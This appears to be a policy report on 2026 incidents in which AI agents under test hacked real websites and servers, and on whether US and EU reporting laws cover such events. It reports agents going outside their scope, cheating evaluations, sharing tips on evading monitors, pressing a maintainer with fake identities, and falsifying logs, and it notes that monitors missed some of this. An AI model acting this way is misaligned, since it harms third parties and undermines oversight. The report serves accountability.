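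The new assessment rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without what came before them. Those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real, which suggests that the model's commitment to the task had affected its judgement.

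The same method weakened the most encouraging part of the July account, in which Anthropic took some comfort that its most recent model had stopped when it realised the target was real. In most of the reruns, that model continued the attack. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better in one respect, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The September account also reports that Opus 4.7 had deleted records from the real company's systems, a fact the July account omitted.

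Newer models seem to have improved. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly sealed. But the September findings suggest that a similar mistake elsewhere could have similar results, and a developer that blamed only the set-up might fix the network and overlook that risk. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly classed the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Monitors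 that block actions live caught this behaviour reliably, so a system that watches what the model does would protect an agency better.

Anthropic had little to gain commercially from publishing a harsher judgement of its own products, which makes the judgement more credible. But it is still a self-assessment, published before METR had finished its investigation.

### UK AISI's own test

The British incident is the only publicly known case from a test that a government body ran. UK AISI made 122 attempts with seven models on two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

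In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Detection was much faster than in Anthropic's incidents, partly by luck. General security monitoring raised the alarm because an agent had used a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The institute told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing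 its account. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) gives the publication date as August 4.

The timing raises a question about what developers tell public testers. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on July 23 and had identified the Mythos 5 break-in by July 24. UK AISI used the same model in 43 of its 122 attempts, and agents in its test began acting outside their scope on July 25. Neither organisation's account mentions Anthropic warning the institute before then. The institute could have acted without a private warning, since OpenAI's announcement of July 21 was already public, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access. Even so, Anthropic took six days from discovery to publication, which seems quick by the standards of public disclosure but was too slow for UK AISI, which was testing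 the same model that week.

### The German wiki and other websites

OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations. The agents made thousands of edits to the site, which had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

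OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5, a day after the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report on it. The company did not say when it had found out. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives two reasons to think that it had known for some time. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The evidence that OpenAI was slow to disclose the episode is fairly strong, but the length of the delay is uncertain.

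OpenAI said the episode was similar to cases it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. This argument has some merit, because anyone could edit the wiki and the agents did not need to break in. But the moderators were clearly trying to remove the posts, and OpenAI could have contacted them privately whether or not it announced the episode publicly. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress had also asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer.

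Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that by September 9 researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more outside websites. A week later the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy, along with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. People at the company may have known about some of that behaviour for much of that time.

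### Government websites

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two SEC websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the agents had collected only public information and that the company had found no use of SEC credentials or changes to SEC data. OpenAI said it was notifying organisations when it found a potential effect on their systems, and that a notice did not necessarily mean a security incident had occurred. It did not give the dates of the activity or of any notice to the two agencies, so the delays cannot be calculated.

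The attempt to hack the Education Department came to light separately. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to the department's civil rights data site on June 17, including a basic, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The researchers, led by the lab Transluce, notified the department on September 25. It replied that its reviews had found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI said it was examining Transluce's findings.

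The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is good but not conclusive. More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and many accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have typed either. Cable and colleagues are more cautious about similar failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada in May and June, which they do not confidently attribute to the company.

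In the Education Department case, which did not come from a hacking test, the requests closely match a question in a public benchmark for web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported race-related harassment or bullying. The agents apparently tried to get around the site's normal filters while looking for a statistic. An agency could therefore be affected by a test incident without having a contract with the developer or taking part in a cyber test. The Education Department learned of its case only because outside researchers found traces of the requests in a Portuguese web archive.

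## Which reporting rules cover an incident in a government test

Even if OpenAI had been the first to notice the Education Department case, US law probably would not have required it to tell the department or a regulator. Three states require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", but most events qualify only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a billion dollars. A federal rule for critical infrastructure is unfinished, and the federal guidance on AI test incidents is voluntary. The EU's rule may cover smaller events, but it excludes some military work.

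### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. All three cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and they define an incident in almost identical words.

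| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
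| Reports open to records requests | No | No | No |
| First anonymised summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Yields to a federal contract | Yes, where the two strictly conflict | No such clause | No such clause |

Any of the following is a critical safety incident:

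- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

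A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A break-in during a cyber test meets the conduct requirement, but it will almost never be large enough to qualify. Data counts as property under these laws, but if a model copied 500 records, they would have to be worth an average of more than $2 million each to exceed the threshold.

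The better reading is that a catastrophic risk has not come about until the harm is that large, though a lawyer could argue that a smaller loss also counts if it came from a risk that might have grown to that size. The bill's history supports a narrow reading. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

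The threshold for reporting a loss of control over a model is much lower, because one injury is enough. None of the three laws defines "loss of control". A developer would probably have to report it if a model got into a hospital's network during a test and interrupted a patient's treatment, but probably not if the model copied every patient's records without affecting the equipment.

New York's deadline is harder to postpone than California's. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company could not gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, though a cloud provider can under FedRAMP's rules.

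Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these penalties. The penalties are small relative to that revenue. OpenAI, for example, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes at its current run rate.

None of the three laws requires the developer to warn the company whose server its model entered. State officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but they don't have to. The affected company can file a report itself, since the states must also accept reports from the public. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

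### How the state laws treat a test

Only the deception category has an exception for evaluations. It covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. A capture-the-flag test is designed to find out whether a model can hack, so the exception would not clearly cover lies the model also told its developer's monitors during the test. It would cover deception in a test of whether a model can slip past its monitors. If the model escaped from that kind of test and attacked a third party, the developer might still argue that the deception took place in the context of the evaluation.

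The definition has a larger gap for government work because it covers only deception that is aimed at the developer and subverts the developer's own controls. When an agency or a contractor runs a test on its own network, the monitors may not belong to the developer. A model that deceived only the agency's supervisors would not meet the definition.

A developer must report a critical safety incident involving its model even if somebody else was running the test. But the deadline depends on what the developer knows, and it may not know about an incident on a classified network. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The agency would know, but an agency that only uses a model is not a frontier developer, so it has no duty to report under these laws.

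All three laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. If the NSA lawfully used a model to disable a foreign power grid, the operation would not count as a catastrophic risk even if it caused deaths. A test that accidentally entered an American company's server is harder to classify, because the test was a lawful federal activity but nobody had authorised the intrusion. The classification would matter only if the harm or the danger were enormous.

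A regulator could also learn of a smaller incident less directly. Normally every three months, large developers must send each state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. A developer that took a test incident seriously might well mention it there, but these summaries are also closed to the public, and work for an outside agency may not count as internal use.

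### When a federal contract overrides SB 53

SB 53 gives way to a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, but only "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the contract. For a test run for an agency, the effect would depend on what the contract requires:

- If the developer must tell the agency about an incident within 72 hours, there is no conflict. It can tell both the agency and California.
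- If the contract forbids the developer to tell anyone else about the test, it cannot obey both, and the contract prevails.
- If the developer needs the agency's permission to disclose anything, there is probably no strict conflict until it has asked and the agency has refused.

The words "to the extent" should limit how much information a conflicting contract keeps out of a report. California's form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A developer could often supply these without naming a classified system, in which case only the secret details would conflict with the contract.

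The clause also applies only to the developer's own contract with a federal body. A test for UK AISI would fall outside it. So would a model that reaches the Pentagon through Palantir, unless the developer had a separate federal contract. An OTA is a binding agreement, so a court would probably treat it as a contract here. It is less clear whether a court would treat an unpaid testing agreement with CAISI the same way.

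Federal secrets need some protection from state disclosure rules, and a state could not reasonably expect a company to break a promise to the Pentagon. But the clause lets the two parties most likely to be embarrassed by an incident agree in advance to keep it from the regulator. No public evidence shows that anyone has used it this way. The clause covers the whole act, including its whistleblower chapter. That chapter otherwise bars developers from using contracts to stop certain safety employees from reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

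New York's law has no clause like California's, and neither do the operative sections of Illinois's. Federal law on classified information would override both state laws, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. An ordinary confidentiality clause in an unclassified contract is a weaker reason not to report. From January 2027, a developer might have to report to New York and Illinois an incident that its contract allowed it to keep from California.

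### The European Union's broader rule

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Article 55 requires providers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no billion-dollar threshold. It can also be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a privacy violation might qualify even if nobody was hurt.

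Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Article 55 itself requires a report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they are complying. They run from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
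| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25. The company had publicly announced its role by then.

OpenAI also reported the German wiki episode to the Commission, which confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it was on time. The law may not have required the report, since a company might report a doubtful case to be safe. Still, the filing shows the value of having a regulator to report to, because OpenAI had reportedly refused to answer similar questions from members of Congress. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had stonewalled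 Congress while answering the EU.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion would cover a version of a model built only for an army's classified network. It would not cover a general-purpose model on sale to the public, because the provider's duties come from selling it in Europe, and one military customer does not make the product exclusively military. It is less clear whether the provider must report something the model did during a military test. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which a developer could cite if the model was unreleased.

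The EU's potential penalties are far larger than the American ones. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

### The unfinished federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law passed in 2022, could eventually require some of these incidents to be reported to CISA. Once CISA issues a final rule, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the delay partly to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The rule did not come out in September, and on November 10 it was still awaiting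 White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

CISA has added questions about attackers' techniques to its incident form. The answers could help it recognise that the same model carried out several break-ins, but only if the victims report them.

CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, which is a poor fit for AI tests because the victim may not know about the attack. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the break-in. The developer may know, but CIRCIA would not require it to report an attack on somebody else's system.

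### One incident under every rule

Suppose a frontier developer tests a model for a defence agency under an ordinary Pentagon contract that doesn't restrict disclosure to regulators. During the test, the model enters a private American company's server and copies 500 customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not deceive its developer. The company whose records were copied does no defence work, and the public can buy the same model in the United States and Europe. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force.

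| Rule | Covered? | Deciding words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | "death or bodily injury"; "more than one billion dollars" | No injury, and the loss is far too small |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The same | The same definition |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | The same | The same definition |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | "serious"; "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The model is a civilian product, but the test was military and the harm was in the US |
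| CIRCIA | No | "substantial cyber incidents" | No final rule; later, only a critical-infrastructure victim would report |
| Pentagon's 72-hour clause | No | "covered defense information" | The server holds none |
| FedRAMP | No | "federal customer data" | The records belong to a private company |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | Unclear, and only if OpenAI is the developer | "misalignment" | The company may blame the test set-up instead of the model |
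| October 2026 federal guidance | Yes, but voluntary | "significant uninstructed actions" | Nobody told the model to enter the server |

No American rule in the table requires the developer to report the incident. State data-breach laws may require the company to notify its customers if the records contain sensitive details such as Social Security numbers. But the company would first have to discover the copying or hear about it from the developer.

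The incident would fall under all three state laws if loss of control had caused even one injury. If the model had hidden the intrusion from its developer, the deception category might apply, depending on how dangerous the behaviour looked. If the customer records had belonged to people in Europe, the case for reporting the incident under the AI Act would be much stronger.

### Would these laws have covered the 2026 events?

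After the wiki episode came to light, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". His statement is largely accurate for most of the year's incidents. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published estimate puts the damage close to $1 billion. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

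The deception category makes the statement less certain for OpenAI. On the German wiki, its agents exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. If they used those tips against OpenAI's own monitoring, that would look a lot like deceiving the developer, and the tests they were cheating on don't seem to have been designed to provoke it. But it would be hard to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the agents were mostly posting messages on a neglected website.

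In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the danger is easier to establish than the deception. The agents carried out a real cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the ways a catastrophe could begin under SB 53. But they were trying to trick a scoring program, which is not clearly part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". A regulator could point to both the attack and the agents' secret message board, and argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown how dangerous they could be. OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to get better scores.

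The other cases fit less well. Nothing in Anthropic's published accounts suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic during its break-ins. In UK AISI's test, an agent deceived the maintainer of a software project, but deceiving an outsider doesn't count.

Johnston was therefore right about most of the incidents but a little too definite about OpenAI's. OpenAI may have filed a report in California. The state keeps such reports confidential, so the lack of a public one does not indicate whether OpenAI filed one.

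Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident. Broadening the definition of a critical safety incident would not achieve this on its own, because the reports would still be secret and the annual summaries anonymous. California's law requires officials to review some of its definitions every year, including "frontier model", but not this one. Changing the rules may be easier in New York, where a new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements and could perhaps ask for reports of lesser incidents without a new statute.

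### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode in early September, it promised a voluntary framework. In a post on X quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. The company said the framework would follow within weeks and that it was also working with dozens of regulators around the world.

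The promised framework appeared within about two weeks. OpenAI later made a disclosure about the SEC and Census Bureau sites that none of the state laws would clearly have required, which suggests that the promise led to some real openness.

The framework's focus on misalignment could exclude some serious events. Anthropic first thought that the test set-up was mainly to blame for its break-ins. If it had kept to that view, it could have concluded in good faith that it had no misalignment to report under a policy like OpenAI's, even though the victims would have suffered the same intrusions.

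SB 53 could make such a promise enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for breaking it. If OpenAI put its disclosure policy in that framework, California's attorney general could sue when the company failed to follow it. While the policy remains separate and voluntary, the attorney general has much weaker grounds to sue, although SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

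### The October 2026 guidance

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October goes further than any of the state laws. The last three of its ten practices cover reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In the invented case, a developer that followed all three would tell the company about its records, which no American rule in the table requires.

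The agencies wrote the guidance after a summer of break-ins by models under test. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists Google among the companies involved and reports that many researchers at frontier developers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. If so, requiring a full report on each one could overwhelm a small government office. The agencies tell companies to set their own criteria for scoring severity and leave a common scale for future work. Until there is one, two companies could score the same incident differently, and only one of them might report it.

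The guidance is clearly meant to cover government tests. Hale (2026) writes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Developers often supply such models for cyber tests. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) called the guidance particularly crucial for people who protect national security systems, including those at defence contractors. The NSA describes control incidents there as actions with "real-world impacts", but the guidance also covers actions that affect nobody outside. A developer that relied on the announcement alone might leave out an escape that did no harm.

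When a developer runs a test for an agency, telling that agency about an incident should not count as notifying the government, because the agency may share the blame. If the developer also reported the incident to CISA, officials who had no part in the test would learn the facts, provided they had the right clearances.

The advice on monitoring may matter more than the advice on reporting, because developers took so long to notice most of the 2026 break-ins. In the guidance, the agencies warn companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a test. In June,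 on-call staff at OpenAI had decided that the evaluation could continue.

The October guidance could acquire some legal force through the states. Without waiting for Congress, California and New York can let developers meet their reporting duties by following a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. If either state accepted the guidance, a developer that chose to comply that way would violate state law if it ignored the guidance's reporting standards. Illinois also requires mandatory outside audits, so voluntary guidance would not qualify there.

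## How the public finds out what a developer or agency has not disclosed

Most of the 2026 incidents fell outside US mandatory reporting rules, and the states keep the reports they receive confidential. Outsiders can learn more by requesting government records or relying on Congress and its auditors. They can also read the findings of investigators given access by a developer, search the web for traces, or hear from an employee who decides to talk.

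### Requesting government records

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The law covers records that agencies hold, but not records that only private companies hold. It therefore doesn't cover a transcript of a failed test that exists only on a developer's servers, but it generally applies once the Pentagon has a copy.

A contested request usually goes through four stages:

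1. The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release, or 30 in unusual circumstances.
2. If it refuses, the requester appeals within the agency. If it misses the deadline, the requester can sue immediately.
3. In court, the agency must justify what it withholds. The judge can read the disputed records in private, but judges seldom overrule an agency on national security.
4. The agency releases the rest, often in batches and with passages blacked out.

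Many lawsuits begin because the requester has received no records. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a case in which agencies acknowledged requests about their use of AI in rulemaking but allegedly missed the legal deadline. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) asked a court to make the NSA, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence release records on the NSA's use of AI. In April 2026 another non-profit sued to get an answer about agencies' dealings with Palantir, according to Setty's *Federal Agencies Hit With FOIA Suit Over Palantir Records* (2026).

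Four of FOIA's exemptions matter most for cyber contracts and tests:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. An agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, such as companies' proposals for OTAs. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, whether or not it is classified.
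- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, a company has not had to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Agencies normally consult the company first, and it can sue to stop a release.
- Exemption 5 covers advice and drafts that officials produce before reaching a decision. It does not cover a signed contract.

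The Intercept avoided a dispute over the last of these exemptions by asking only for final contracts. It still had to sue, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government gave two reasons for redactions, military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, which correspond most closely to exemptions 1 and 4. When The Intercept published its findings in September 2026, it was still waiting for the other companies' agreements on classified networks.

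The lawsuit also did not resolve the dispute over "minimal refusal rates". Days after withdrawing the first answer, the government's lawyer told the reporters that the document they had was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, the Pentagon official, said he would explain how the mistake had happened and then stopped replying. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out its having been in an earlier one.

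The most revealing document in the release showed that the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refuses. If the Pentagon's account is right, the reporters had asked it to leave that document out, and the public learned this only because the Pentagon included it by mistake.

UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The department has 20 working days to answer a request, and anyone refused can complain to the Information Commissioner for free, without going to court. The exemption for commercial interests is weaker than the American one, because officials must weigh the harm to the company against the public interest in disclosure. But the department could refuse to release test results that a developer supplied in confidence, and information from or about GCHQ is exempt regardless of the public interest. Much of the institute's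 cyber work could involve GCHQ, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ.

### Congress

Members of Congress can question witnesses in public, hear secrets in closed session and write to companies. Committees can also subpoena documents, though a senator acting alone cannot.

A hearing is of limited use if legislators don't know what to ask. On June 4, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents and cybersecurity, with witnesses including a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026) has the transcript). About a week earlier, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI had not announced this, so the members had no particular reason to ask about it.

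Closed briefings can reveal more, but the public has to rely on what members choose to repeat. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems shows how imprecise those accounts can be. Not all private briefings involve secrets. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged an hour-long one for September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI, but presumably was still bound by the company's confidentiality terms.

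Two senators sent OpenAI detailed questions after its August report. Richard Blumenthal wrote on September 9, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. He requested a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*. He also asked when OpenAI had learned about the German wiki and when it had told the board's safety committee about the breaches. He asked for answers by September 24. Josh Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, as part of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

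Hawley's inquiry may have more force because the committee behind it can issue subpoenas. But a company can answer either letter privately, and neither senator has to publish the reply. OpenAI disclosed its agents' use of the SEC and Census Bureau sites on September 25, the day after Blumenthal's deadline. The letter may have prompted that disclosure, but OpenAI had already adopted its own reporting framework, which could equally explain it.

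The Senate also received written testimony about the Hugging Face incident from METR's president, Chris Painter. The testimony, which METR dates to September 30, put an outside investigator's account on the public record, although METR had already published its main findings in August.

### GAO's undercover test of chatbots

Auditors can sometimes test a developer's models without its permission. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four produced feasible plans. Two described attacks with explosives intended to cause mass casualties, and two described attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and the other with firearms.

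Each platform took less than 12 hours. Safeguards activated in every case, refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got around them with common techniques. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable. The information was not new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

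GAO named the four products but labeled their results Platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which chatbot produced which plan. This avoids telling an attacker which product to use, but it also means no company has to answer for its own result. The platforms planned different attacks, so readers could not use the results to rank them even if they knew which product was which. GAO also published a 12-minute interview and a transcript for the general public along with the report.

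The tests were about physical attacks, not hacking, and covered the products that the public uses. GAO could use the same method, posing as a customer, to test a commercial chatbot's cyber safeguards, but it would need the agency to give it access to a model that runs only on a classified network.

### Investigators inside the companies

METR has had the deepest access of any outside group that publishes its findings on these incidents. Donations fund it, and it had secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

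After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access. The first visit lasted two days. After the team raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

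OpenAI limited the investigation in several ways:

- It set the period at June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier incidents in training.
- The investigators were not asked to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, or to confirm the claims in its report.
- OpenAI could redact non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100.

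Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, complained that OpenAI had provided data for only one week. METR's formal review period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from July 7 or later, so one week is close to what it saw. More importantly, METR did not verify OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff missed, so readers rely mostly on OpenAI for what its employees knew, although they have independent evidence of what the agents did.

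The investigation still found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. An auditor or regulator who relies on a model's own log could be misled. The volume of data also forced METR to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, which weakens its analysis.

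Similar investigations may be harder with newer models. Blumenthal's letter, citing a post on X by the AI researcher Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September, was "less monitorable". The letter also says that safety researchers, including some who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, have warned that technical changes in the model could make abuse harder to detect. On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

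METR also depends on companies' willingness to invite it back. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other developers from opening up affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is a good reason to trust METR's honesty, but it suggests that a body with a legal right of access could write more freely.

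Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have changed. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the METR reviewers saw only an internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

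More access for METR did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and could state its main conclusions freely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

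In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for the public to rely on evaluators' private judgement. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence and challenge the reasoning. Anthropic would reply that some of its information could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

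METR's work on Anthropic's own four break-ins should be a better test of how much a developer will let an investigator say about its failures. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR's list of updates, which runs to November 5, includes none on these incidents, but the list omits some of METR's larger reports.

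None of these published terms gives METR access to an agency's classified tests. An investigator working at a developer can see only what the developer has, which may not include an agency's prompts. Fortune (2026) argues for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. It cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who says people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Unlike American crash investigators, METR cannot subpoena records and has to request them.

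### Tracing agents from public websites

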